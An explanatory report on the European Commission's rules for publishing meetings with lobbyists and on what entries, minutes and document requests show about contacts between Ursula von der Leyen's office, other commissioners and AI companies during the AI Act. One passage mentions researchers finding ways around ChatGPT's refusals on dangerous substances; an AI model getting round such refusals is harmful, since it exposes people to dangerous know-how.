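# Ursula von der Leyen's published meetings with AI companies

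## What the Commission must publish about the President's meetings

The European Commission is the executive branch of the European Union (EU). It proposes nearly all EU laws, including the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Ursula von der Leyen has been its President since December 2019 and began a second five-year term in December 2024. EU rules use the term "interest representatives" for the companies, trade associations, NGOs and consultancies that try to influence the Commission. Since December 2014, the Commission's most senior people have had to publish their meetings with interest representatives online. Any count of von der Leyen's meetings with Microsoft, Google or OpenAI while the AI Act took shape has to start with those lists, but they leave out some meetings.

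Von der Leyen's meeting register consists of two lists, both linked from the European Commission's *Transparency* page for her office. One covers meetings with the President, and the other covers meetings with her cabinet, the political advisers who work for her personally. Published claims often merge the two, but an adviser's meeting with Google does not count as a meeting between Google and the President. The Commission keeps her 2019–2024 term on a separate page.

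The other commissioners publish their own meetings and those of their cabinets. The civil servants who run the Commission's departments, called directorates-general (DGs), also publish their meetings. One of these departments, DG CONNECT, handles digital policy. None of these meetings belongs in a count of the President's meetings.

### What an entry contains

*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* sets the current rules. The entry for a meeting must give the date, the location, the commissioner or cabinet members who took part, the interest representative and the subject. The 2014 rules required the same five facts.

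In practice, the Commission can publish very little about a meeting. Castro (2021), in *Meetings of Cabinet members of President Ursula von der Leyen with organisations*, quotes two entries in a request to the Commission for the related documents. The insurers' association Insurance Europe met the President's cabinet on 2 September 2021, and the subject line listed solvency rules, sustainable-finance disclosures and the needs of retail investors. The entry for the employers' federation BusinessEurope, dated 18 May 2021, gives the subject only as "Taxonomy Delegated Act (Art 8)". This identifies the legal text discussed but not what BusinessEurope wanted done to it.

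Entries also do not name the lobbyists. The 2014 rules allowed an individual's name to appear if that person consented. The 2024 decision removed that option, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has since objected in a case about a June 2024 meeting between another commissioner's cabinet and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission ask lobbyists for consent whenever someone requests their names. The Commission refused because its rules concern organisations and it treats whatever a representative says in a meeting as the organisation's view. An entry for OpenAI would therefore look the same whether its chief executive or a junior policy officer attended.

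### The rules of 2014, 2018 and 2024

Von der Leyen inherited the rules for her first term from her predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker. The *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014* (European Commission, 2014) applied from 1 December 2014 and gave commissioners two weeks after a meeting to publish an entry about it. A similar decision covered directors-general. These rules were in force from the day the Commission proposed the AI Act to the day it became law.

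The 2014 text defined a meeting as a "bilateral encounter", so on a strict reading a round table with five chief executives did not count. It also let the Commission withhold an entry if publishing it could harm certain interests, including market stability, sensitive commercial information and ongoing investigations. For both reasons, a gap in the lists for 2019 to 2024 is weak evidence that no meeting took place. The 2024 decision dropped the word "bilateral" and has no withholding clause.

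The 2014 decision required only publication. Article 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 31 January 2018 on a Code of Conduct* (2018) also limits whom Commissioners and their cabinets may meet. If an organisation is of a kind covered by the Transparency Register, the EU's database of lobby groups, they may meet it only if it is listed there. The rule works only if someone checks the register. In spring 2020 von der Leyen was criticised for holding a videoconference with the vaccine maker CureVac, which was not registered at the time. *Lobbying in lockdown* (Alessandro, 2020), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, took up that criticism.

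On 4 December 2024, days into von der Leyen's second term, the Commission replaced the 2014 rules with two new decisions. One covers commissioners and their cabinets. The other, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024), extends the duty to publish meetings and the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists to every manager from the secretary-general down to heads of unit. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns on lobbying rules, put the number of officials who must publish at 1,500, up from around 400. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, counted some 1,100 newly covered officials, which is consistent with that increase. In a notice on the EU Transparency Register (2024) website, the EU institutions warned lobbyists that they could no longer meet even a head of unit without registering.

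Kergueno found 5,813 published meetings between the start of the new term and 8 April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. Most of that increase probably comes from the extension, which requires more officials to publish, rather than from more lobbying. The extension did not change the President's own two lists, because the rules already covered her and her cabinet. It matters more for AI policy at lower levels, where directors and heads of unit began to publish their meetings only after the AI Act had become law.

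The new decisions cancelled the old ones from 6 December 2024 but applied only from 1 January 2025. Taken literally, this means that no detailed publication rules applied for almost four weeks, although the Code of Conduct's general duty to publish remained throughout.

### When minutes became compulsory

Minutes of the President's meetings with lobbyists have been compulsory since 1 January 2025. Before that, the Commission had only a note to the heads of all cabinets, sent on 27 January 2021, in which its secretary-general, Ilze Juhansone, recommended concise minutes of meetings with interest representatives.

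The Commission and the European Ombudsman disagreed in 2024 about how binding that note was, after a journalist complained that the Commission had no minutes for 15 meetings. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s record keeping in relation to meetings*, Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, treated the note as a requirement to keep meaningful records. The Commission had told her it was only an internal recommendation. It cited a 2007 judgment in which an EU court found that the Council, the body of member-state governments, had not broken the access-to-documents law by failing to produce minutes. The note's wording supports the Commission's reading, since it describes minutes as "in line with the principle of good public administration", which is phrased as advice.

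The complaint gives some idea of how well the advice worked. The Commission had minutes for six of the 15 meetings. It had drawn up none for seven others, arguing that preparatory papers already covered the content or that the lobbyists had merely presented their positions. The remaining two meetings had never happened. According to the European Ombudsman, the journalist had learned of all 15 from the published records, so it seems that an entry can exist for a meeting that did not take place. The Commission also said that it held documents on the vast majority of the more than 100 other meetings the journalist had asked about. O'Reilly closed the case on 20 November 2024, and two weeks later the Commission made minutes mandatory.

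Under the new rules, the minutes must repeat the facts of the entry and add the main points raised, the positions taken and any conclusions. The Commission set the same two-week deadline for minutes as for entries. Staff have a template to fill in. The Commission released it, along with its internal guidance, in response to *New rules regarding meetings with interest representatives*, a request by the journalist Fanta (2025).

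### Contacts that need no entry

The rules don't cover speeches and public events. The European Commission reasons that information about them is already public. Critics challenged this reasoning with the example of the European Horse Network, a lobby group for the horse industry. Von der Leyen spoke several times at its gatherings, most recently in June 2023, and neither her meeting register nor her public calendar mentioned it. A spokesperson told the news outlet Politico that the events were "institutional communication" because a group of members of the European Parliament had hosted them.

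Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a watchdog that wrote to the Commission with three other groups, replied that the parliamentary group had no official status and that the lobby ran it. The network had also been missing from the Transparency Register since 2019. The network says von der Leyen assured its members in 2023 that their "needs will be taken into account". That assurance is hard to reconcile with a one-way speech. But if the Commission's reading is correct, the President could address AI executives without having to publish an entry.

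A private meeting arranged on the margins of a summit needs an entry, but the rules exempt "spontaneous" meetings, such as a conversation in the corridor, and purely private or social ones. Dinners are less clear, because one organised to discuss policy ought to count even though a purely social one is exempt.

The register of von der Leyen's meetings excludes those with EU or non-EU governments and with international organisations. If a minister lobbies her on behalf of an AI company, the register will not show that meeting. It does cover meetings with lobbying firms that act for foreign governments.

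Two further exemptions could matter for technology companies. The Commission need not publish meetings that form part of an administrative procedure, which may include some meetings about competition investigations. The 2014 version of this exemption covered only procedures under the commissioner's own responsibility. The 2024 decision also added an exemption for meetings at which an outsider answers a "direct and specific" request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. A meeting at which an AI developer answers the Commission's technical question may therefore go unpublished, even though explaining a model can be hard to separate from arguing about how to regulate it.

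Neither the 2014 nor the 2024 decision mentions telephone calls, video calls or text messages. A scheduled video call fits the definition of a meeting well enough, and the President's cabinet has logged at least one. The file the Commission released to Castro for the Insurance Europe entry is titled "Videoconference with Insurance Europe". By the same logic, a scheduled phone call should count, but an unplanned one probably should not.

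The best-known dispute about von der Leyen's contacts with a company concerns text messages, which are hardly meetings. According to heise online's *Signal Messenger*, an EU court found that the Commission had no plausible explanation for the disappearance of her texts with the chief executive of Pfizer. In a separate case, over a text from the French president, the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to keep such messages in future. Her request, as described in Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman calls on Commission to keep all future SMS exchanges*, concerned messages with heads of state, prime ministers and ministers, so it would not cover a text from the head of an AI company.

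### The Transparency Register and the watchdog databases

The meeting register is separate from the Transparency Register, though people often confuse the two, and even the European Ombudsman wrote that the Transparency Register records meetings. The Transparency Register is a database of nearly 13,000 lobby organisations, with the spending and staff that each one declares. Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it jointly. Under the 2021 agreement behind it, publishing meetings is an extra measure that each EU institution may adopt for itself. The Transparency Register website accordingly lists the registered-only rule under "conditionality" and the publication of meetings under "complementary transparency measures".

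A company can declare millions of euros in lobbying costs in the Transparency Register without ever having met the President, so the register alone cannot show whether a meeting took place.

Two watchdog websites combine the two kinds of data. Integrity Watch EU's *Commission Meetings* is a searchable table of Commission meetings since November 2014, which users can sort by date, host, subject or organisation and split by Commission term. Transparency International EU, which runs the site, rebuilt the table in 2022, when the Commission began releasing its meeting lists as open data, and it now updates daily. Kergueno explains that if three companies attend one meeting, the site lists it under each of them, which is useful for studying access but inflates a simple count of meetings. The Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024, so anyone looking for AI meetings since then has to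 search the subject lines for keywords.

LobbyFacts gives each lobby group a page with its meetings and declarations, and keeps registrations after they lapse. Corporate Europe Observatory used it to show that the horse lobby's registration had expired in 2019. Both sites depend on what the Commission publishes, so neither can show a meeting that the Commission left out.

### The AI laws and the rules on meetings, by date

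The AI Act went through its main stages under the 2014 rules. The GPAI code of practice helps makers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the Act. Work on it began before the rules changed and continued afterwards. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, came entirely after the change.

The omnibus is now in force. The European Parliament announced its approval in a press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026), and by late July the Slovenian news site Siol.net had reported in *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* that the law had entered into force. A briefing by Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but that does not fit with a vote in June.

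The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The ban took effect this month, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

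| Date | Step | What the President and her cabinet had to publish |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Entries |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | Entries |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal in trilogue, the closed talks that settle a law's final text | Entries |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Entries |
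| Autumn 2024 to July 2025 | Experts draft the GPAI code and the Commission publishes it | Entries; minutes as well from 1 January 2025 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act | Entries and minutes |
| May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal on the omnibus | Entries and minutes |
| June to July 2026 | Parliament approves the omnibus and it enters into force | Entries and minutes |

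## What the entries show about AI companies

Public sources point to 13 contacts between AI companies and von der Leyen or her cabinet from December 2019 to June 2026. Von der Leyen took part in five of them. Only two of those five were meetings with a single company (Google in March 2022 and OpenAI in June 2023).

The table relies on copies, requests and news reports rather than the Commission's own lists, so the true number of meetings may be higher. The Microsoft rows come from a LobbyFacts copy of the meeting register. The Google rows come from access-to-documents requests. These give a date, a company, and the President or an adviser, and their wording probably follows the register. "Press" means that journalists reported the contact, though the Commission may also have published an entry.

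| Date | Company | Who took part | Subject or occasion | Traceable through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2019 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Data, artificial intelligence, ePrivacy | Copy of the register |
| 14 Jul 2020 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Green Deal and digital issues | Copy of the register |
| 21 Jan 2021 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Illegal content online, Digital Services Act | Copy of the register |
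| 10 Feb 2021 | Google | Cabinet | Not given | Document request |
| 12 Apr 2021 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Digital compass, sovereignty, recovery plan | Copy of the register |
| 28 Feb 2022 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Digital policy, especially competition rules | Copy of the register |
| 30 Mar 2022 | Google | President | Not given | Document request |
| 7 Feb 2023 | Microsoft | Cabinet | Meeting a new Microsoft vice-president | Copy of the register |
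| 1 Jun 2023 | OpenAI | President | Visit by Sam Altman | Press |
| 27 Jun 2023 | Google | Cabinet | Not given | Document request |
| Late Apr 2026 | European Tech Creators, a group that includes Mistral | President | Industry dialogue | Press |
| Jun 2026 | European Tech Creators, including Mistral | President | Regulation, mergers, single market | Press |
| 17 Jun 2026 | Anthropic, among other technology firms | President | G7 session on AI | Press |

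The table has no row for Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. This is only weak evidence that they never met the President's office, because Microsoft is the only company here whose published meetings are available as a full list, and that list stops in February 2025.

### Microsoft's record

LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* lists 221 Commission meetings between December 2014 and 15 February 2025. Just over 100 took place during von der Leyen's presidency, and six of those were with her cabinet. Her adviser Anthony Whelan attended all six, and none of the entries names her as a participant.

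Between May 2022 and February 2025, which covers most of the negotiations on the AI Act, her cabinet had only one listed meeting, on 7 February 2023, when Whelan met Microsoft's new vice-president for European affairs "on digital topics". In the same period, nine entries for other parts of the Commission mention AI or language models. Three are for Margrethe Vestager, the competition chief who also oversaw digital policy, and her cabinet. Another three are for Věra Jourová, the vice-president for values and transparency, and mostly concern elections. The cabinet of Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, held two of the meetings, and Johannes Hahn, the budget commissioner, held one. Only one of all 221 subject lines names the AI Act, for a meeting with Werner Stengg, an adviser to Vestager, on 2 March 2023.

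The older entries connect the President's cabinet a little more closely to AI policy. On 20 December 2019, less than three weeks into von der Leyen's presidency, Whelan and Microsoft discussed "Data, artificial intelligence, ePrivacy", the only one of the six subject lines that mentions AI. The Commission was due to present its first plans for a European approach to AI two months later. On 12 April 2021, nine days before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the two sides met on Microsoft Teams. The subject line for that call lists digital targets, sovereignty and the recovery plan, but not the Act.

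Von der Leyen and Microsoft may have discussed artificial intelligence under the subject "digital issues", which is broad enough to include the AI Act. Microsoft lists artificial intelligence first among the EU policies it tries to influence. The subject lines include only what the cabinet chose to write down, which was sometimes very little. One 2022 entry for another commissioner, Thierry Breton, gives the subject as "Will follow".

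The total of 221 is also too high. LobbyFacts has warned since July 2024 that some meetings appear twice, probably because the Commission edited the entries after publishing them. Two entries for the home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, on 3 October 2022 seem to describe the same meeting. One of them, unusually, names a lobbyist, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, but wrongly lists him as chief executive. The six cabinet meetings all have different dates and subjects, so they are probably not duplicates.

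### Google's meeting with the President

In *Meeting between Google and President von der Leyen*, Holder (2022) asked the Commission for documents about von der Leyen's meeting with Google on 30 March 2022. Palstra (2022) made a separate request for the campaign group Global Witness, in *Access to documents request*. The Commission released short notes of the meeting to both of them, which confirm that it took place. It also released a thank-you letter from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which suggests that he attended in person.

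Pichai also had an appointment with Vestager that day, according to Reuters. That meeting doesn't count as access to the President, though the files that Holder received cover both meetings.

The evidence for Google's meetings with the cabinet is more uneven. Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, a German watchdog, asked about two meetings with Whelan. In response to *2021-02-10 Google Meeting*, the Commission released documents on a meeting held ten weeks before the AI Act proposal. In response to *2023-06-27 Cabinet member of Ursula von der Leyen meeting with Google* (Duffy, 2024), it said it held no documents. The 2023 meeting is the least certain in the table, since the Ombudsman's inquiry suggested that an entry can exist for a meeting that never happened.

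### Sam Altman's visit in June 2023

In late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might consider leaving Europe if it could not comply with the coming AI rules. On 30 May, a Commission spokesperson announced that von der Leyen would meet him on 1 June, but gave no further detail. Meijer reported both the remark and the announcement for Reuters in *EU’s von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday*.

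Von der Leyen posted a photograph of the meeting on Twitter. She wrote that AI "can fuel huge progress and improve our lives" but that "we must mitigate risks and build trust". She added that the EU would work with partners towards "trustworthy AI". As quoted in *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* (Goyal, 2023), the post does not mention the AI Act or Altman's remark about leaving.

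Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act 13 days later. The timing is weak evidence that Altman got a softer law by threatening to leave and then seeing the President, because the vote was Parliament's, not the Commission's, and OpenAI had been in contact with Commission officials for more than a year. The names of files released to da Silva, in *Exchanges with OpenAI*, suggest that OpenAI met DG CONNECT in April and June 2022 and its director-general, Roberto Viola, on 31 March 2023. OpenAI also met Vestager's cabinet that day, according to a list of meetings in a request by Vranken (2023). It met the cabinet again on 31 May, the day before Altman saw the President, according to Henning's *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*.

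There is better evidence that those earlier contacts had influence. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* summarises a TIME investigation, which found that amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text Parliament approved. If OpenAI did shape that text, it is unlikely to have done so through a conversation with von der Leyen two weeks before the vote.

It is unclear whether the President's register has an entry for the meeting. The Commission had two weeks to publish one, unless an exception applied. The news reports can't confirm whether it did, because Meijer wrote before the meeting and Goyal wrote the day after. The announcement and the photograph make it hard to argue that von der Leyen hid the meeting, but they don't show whether it was entered in the register.

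### A documented dispute over missing entries

Proving that an entry is missing takes a lot of work, as the dispute over von der Leyen's contacts with the European Horse Network shows. When Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies complained to Juhansone on 30 April 2024, they had dates for the events, largely from the horse sector's publications, and a Commission spokesperson's confirmation that von der Leyen had taken part.

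The letter lists events on 15 October 2019, 16 November 2021 and 8 June 2023. The first should not count, because von der Leyen did not take office until December 2019. For the other two, the groups argued that she had broken the Code of Conduct by failing to publish the meetings and by meeting an unregistered lobby. Transparency Register staff had invited the network to register in April 2022, more than a year before the last event. The network registered only in March 2024, on the day Politico published its story.

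The groups asked Juhansone to assess what had gone wrong and suggested appointing an ethics guardian to advise the President. The Commission's known answer is what its spokesperson had already told Politico, that these were not lobby meetings. Both sides agree that von der Leyen was there but disagree about whether the rules required an entry.

Nobody disputes that von der Leyen met Altman, and the rules almost certainly required an entry for the meeting. Only the President's list for June 2023 can show whether there is one.

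### The same executives and other commissioners

AI executives have met other commissioners much more often than von der Leyen. In early 2020, weeks before the Commission's first AI plans were due, Pichai met Vestager and Frans Timmermans, the vice-president in charge of the Green Deal. He asked them for "proportionate" regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Industry giants make their voices heard*. In May 2023 he returned to Brussels to see several commissioners, including Breton, the internal market commissioner. Euronews' *'We can't afford to wait'* reported that the visit produced a proposal for a voluntary AI pact to fill the gap until the law applied. Altman met von der Leyen about a week later, and her tweet dealt less directly with AI rules than Pichai's talks with Breton had.

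The pattern continued while Parliament and the Council settled the Act. OpenAI met Breton's cabinet on 26 September 2023, according to a request by Henning (2023). Vestager met OpenAI and Google on 12 January 2024, a month after the political deal. Gennet's *Vestager and tech, AI* lists both companies along with Apple. A second request by Gennet adds Nvidia on the same day and Mistral, the French AI developer, on 25 April. In 2025 Mistral also met Commissioners Stéphane Séjourné in March and Michael McGrath and Ekaterina Zaharieva in October. In *Meetings with Mistral AI*, Pouré requested the documents on all three meetings. Séjourné, who handles industrial strategy, met Mistral while experts were drafting the GPAI code.

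By 2026 commissioners were travelling to the companies. The competition chief, Teresa Ribera, was due to meet Pichai, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in San Francisco on 24 March, and Amazon's Andy Jassy the next day. Foo's *EU antitrust chief meets Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon CEOs amidst AI scrutiny* cites a Commission agenda for the California meetings. Ribera had said that month that she was examining the whole AI supply chain, from training data to chatbots. In April McGrath, the justice and consumer commissioner, met Altman in San Francisco.

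McGrath has held slightly more meetings with American tech and AI giants than Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, according to The Irish Times' *Is Michael McGrath the EU’s Big Tech whisperer?* (2026). Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, told Irish government figures that McGrath was the only person in the Commission with whom the company could get "traction". Kaplan had reasons to flatter an Irish commissioner in front of Irish ministers, but his comment still suggests that companies look for whoever in the Commission will listen, even if that is not the President.

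Advisers also hold many meetings without their commissioners. Stengg, who had the AI Act meeting with Microsoft in 2023, now works for Virkkunen. EU Matrix's *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index* counts 163 meetings that he held without his commissioner between November 2024 and February 2026, compared with 122 that von der Leyen's entire cabinet held without her.

### Three meetings in four months

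Kergueno found that von der Leyen published only three meetings of her own between the beginning of December 2024 and 8 April 2025, the first months of her second term. One was with the World Economic Forum, so at most two were with AI companies. Experts were drafting the GPAI code throughout those months.

The figure soon went out of date. EU Matrix counted 52 meetings that von der Leyen had attended in person by the end of February 2026. Its period starts slightly earlier, but that can hardly explain the difference. She may have met far more lobbyists after April 2025, or the Commission may have added some entries late. Neither count shows how many of the meetings involved AI firms. The three meetings are good evidence that she published little while the code was being drafted, but they reveal little about her second term as a whole.

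For comparison, Virkkunen attended 304 meetings over the period EU Matrix covers, and McGrath 211. Von der Leyen's total is lower partly because a President spends much of her time with heads of government, and the register leaves out those meetings.

### Groups and summits

Von der Leyen's known contacts with AI companies in 2026 all took place in groups. The European Tech Creators group brings together the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, and The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* describes it as a permanent dialogue with the President. Mistral is the only one of the seven companies that mainly builds AI models. The group met her in late April. In June, Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and three other chief executives met her again to argue for fewer rules, easier mergers and a completed single market. Mensch said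 that waiting two years on AI might be too late.

On 7 May, soon after the April meeting, negotiators reached a provisional deal on the omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Next Web writes that the group "appears to be getting what it wants", though it concedes that Germany had been pressing for lighter rules independently. The companies may have helped to speed up the deal, but a delay was already on the agenda because the Commission had proposed the omnibus the previous November.

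Critics were already uneasy about how close the President was to these companies. Centre-left members of Parliament and watchdogs had objected when she made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and it saw no conflict of interest. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, did not mind the word "lobbying" and spoke of "a lobbying exercise for successful Europe". If the group was lobbying, both of its meetings with the President should have entries and minutes, because the current rules also cover group meetings.

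How the rules apply to a summit is less clear. On 17 June 2026, von der Leyen spoke at a G7 session in Evian, France, to heads of government and technology chiefs, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. She told them that the EU and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI". Days earlier, American authorities had made Anthropic block access to its newest models, including Mythos, which the EU had been trying to obtain for its cybersecurity agency. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, EU officials expected to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

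Amodei therefore heard the President argue for European access to models like Anthropic's, which Anthropic and the Commission were already discussing. Yet the Commission could reasonably treat the session as a speech or a meeting with governments, neither of which needs an entry. No separate meeting with Amodei appears in the news report.

### Timing

If companies sought out the President's office when the AI Act was at stake, their meetings should cluster around the main steps in the law's passage. Two of the nine Microsoft and Google meetings fell within 30 days of the proposal, Parliament's vote, the political deal or the Act's entry into force, one with Microsoft in April 2021 and one with Google in June 2023. Those windows cover about 13% of the days between December 2019 and February 2025, so about one meeting would be expected to fall in them by chance. With nine randomly chosen dates,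 at least two would fall in those windows about a third of the time, so this rough test gives little evidence of clustering.

Including Altman's visit would make it three out of ten, which looks a little more like a pattern. But that meeting is in the table because journalists covered it, and journalists pay more attention to AI companies when a vote is near. The Google meetings have a similar problem, because campaigners chose which ones to ask about and may well have picked dates close to the AI Act.

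The longest gap in the table, from the end of June 2023 to April 2026, is more informative than the clusters. It covers the final negotiations on the Act, its entry into force, the whole drafting of the GPAI code and the omnibus proposal. From the start of the gap until at least February 2025, the Commission published no meeting between Microsoft and the President's cabinet, although Microsoft continued to discuss AI with Vestager and Jourová. For Google and OpenAI, the gap may reflect only which meetings people happened to ask about.

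## What the documents behind the meetings reveal

A subject line such as "digital topics" gives little idea of what a company wanted. The minutes, emails and briefings behind a meeting can show this, and anyone in the EU can request them under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom of information law. Minutes became compulsory in 2025. For earlier meetings, such a request was the main way to find out what AI companies had told the Commission.

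### How an entry becomes a request

People requesting documents about a meeting can take its date and the names of those involved from the published entry. In 2025 the lobbying researcher Olivier Hoedeman sent the Commission's justice department a list of meetings held by Commissioner McGrath's cabinet and asked for all the related documents. The list included a meeting with IBM on 29 January about artificial intelligence and data protection, and one with Microsoft on 4 March about topics including "the role of AI". Applicants often use AsktheEU.org, a website that publishes their correspondence with the Commission and any files the Commission releases.

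The Commission has 15 working days to answer after it registers a request. It can extend the deadline once, by another 15 working days, for example if the request covers many documents. If it refuses or does not answer in time, the applicant can file a confirmatory application, an internal appeal with the same time limits. After that, the applicant can complain to the Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, or ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

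The law allows the Commission to withhold documents to protect privacy, commercial interests, international relations or its own decision-making, among other things. The campaign group Privacy International points out in *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* that the Commission must, in principle, interpret these exceptions strictly.

The Commission can even gain time by missing a deadline. In a case the European Ombudsman took up, an applicant asked for documents in February 2024 and appealed after getting no decision by the deadline. The Commission then refused the original request in April, closed the appeal and told the applicant to file a new one.

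### The cabinet's minutes on Microsoft

One of the few requests to cover the President's own office came from a journalist then at the German news site netzpolitik.org. In *Meeting with Microsoft on 21/02/2021*, Fanta (2021) asked for all documents about a meeting between Microsoft and von der Leyen's cabinet, which he had found listed in the published entries. The title gives the wrong month; the meeting took place on 21 January.

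The Commission registered the request on 9 March, extended the deadline from 30 March to 23 April and sent redacted minutes on 13 April. The minutes have a lower file number than the Commission's first reply to Fanta, so staff had evidently filed them before the request arrived.

The correspondence does not describe the conversation, which the register lists as being about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than AI. Fanta's request therefore proves that the cabinet kept a record, but it is not evidence that Microsoft lobbied the President's advisers on the AI Act.

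A year later, Holder (2022) obtained redacted minutes of Whelan's meeting with Microsoft on 28 February 2022 (*Meeting between Microsoft and Cabinet*). So the cabinet kept minutes of at least two of its six listed meetings with the company.

Such minutes can be very short. DG Trade, the Commission's trade department, covered a meeting on 9 January 2020 in three brief paragraphs in its *Report of meeting with Microsoft* (2020). Microsoft, which had asked for the meeting, supported global negotiations on digital trade and wanted trade agreements to focus more on artificial intelligence, including access to data and compatible regulation. The Commission blacked out the participants' names on privacy grounds, and the report does not include its officials' responses.

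### Waiting for the OpenAI files

On 4 May 2023, six weeks before Parliament voted on the AI Act, the Commission registered a request from da Silva for DG CONNECT's correspondence with OpenAI and its records of their meetings. The department extended the deadline to 20 June, citing the large number of documents. It missed that date, repeatedly sent the same apology, and on 11 August promised that the reply was "about to come".

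By 26 September it still had not come, so da Silva filed a confirmatory application, citing the Ombudsman's view that "access delayed is access denied". The Commission extended its deadline for the appeal to 10 November and missed that too, saying internal consultations were still going on.

When DG CONNECT finally answered, it released eight documents along with a cover letter and a list. Four were records of meetings, one of them held in San Francisco. Two others seem to have been OpenAI's responses to public consultations on AI, which the Commission normally publishes anyway.

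The need to consult outside parties is a reasonable explanation for some delays, but it cannot explain all of da Silva's wait. DG CONNECT gave this explanation when Henning (2023), in *Documents related to several meetings 05.09*, asked about OpenAI's meeting with Breton's cabinet, because outside parties had written some of the documents. On 20 June 2023, the day da Silva's extended deadline expired, TIME quoted from Commission records of two OpenAI meetings, having obtained the records through its own requests. Da Silva was probably still waiting for both records.

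The delay also made the files less useful. By the time da Silva received them, Parliament and Council had either reached their political deal on the Act or were at most a few weeks away from it. Her request covered only DG CONNECT, so the files could not settle whether OpenAI had lobbied the President's cabinet.

### What OpenAI asked for

The most informative of the documents TIME obtained was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared OpenAI's requests with the text Parliament approved in June 2023. Most of the requests concerned the Act's "high-risk" category, which brings strict duties such as traceability and human oversight.

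| What OpenAI wanted | What Parliament's text contained |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 | No such label, but a smaller set of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data |
| Removal of an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work | The amendment was gone |
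| Exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |
| Permission to make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no outcome |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The match is close, but it does not prove that the white paper caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. According to Perrigo, the paper went to the Commission and the Council, but the text in question was Parliament's. OpenAI may well have made the same case to members of Parliament, but the white paper alone cannot show that it did.

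OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Perrigo calls Parliament's version the final text, although Parliament had yet to negotiate it with the Council.

Perrigo's account does not link the white paper to von der Leyen or her cabinet, and the documents TIME describes do not cover her conversation with Altman.

OpenAI's white paper reveals much more about its aims than the minutes alone. According to the Commission's record of a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI was worried that officials would treat more systems as high-risk by default and wanted to know "how they could help". An unnamed Commission source told TIME that the company had not said what good regulation would look like. The white paper did so in detail three months after the meeting. A request for minutes alone could miss the document in which a company sets out the wording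 it wants.

At the other meeting TIME describes, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. It told officials that it could adjust the model to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had shown ways around such refusals. The Commission's record is good evidence that OpenAI made the claim, but not that the claim was true.

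### Minutes without a request

The new duty to publish minutes makes part of this process unnecessary. OpenAI met the cabinet of Ribera, the competition commissioner, on 24 September 2025, and journalists were quoting the minutes by 9 October, 15 days later. Da Silva's files took more than six months.

The subject line was "Competition policy and Digital Markets Act", which is the EU's law on the market power of large online platforms. According to the minutes, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, OpenAI found it hard to compete with "entrenched companies" in markets from cloud computing to apps. It wanted regulators to act in time to stop large platforms from locking in their customers, and it called access to key data "essential". OpenAI therefore wanted more regulation on competition, which a reader could not have learned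 from the subject line alone.

The minutes name no company except OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025), however, opens with concerns about Google, Microsoft and Apple. According to PYMNTS, those names came from an unnamed source. They are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the minutes. AppleInsider later wrote, without mentioning the unnamed source, that OpenAI had met Ribera's representatives to discuss how Apple and others were "entrenched".

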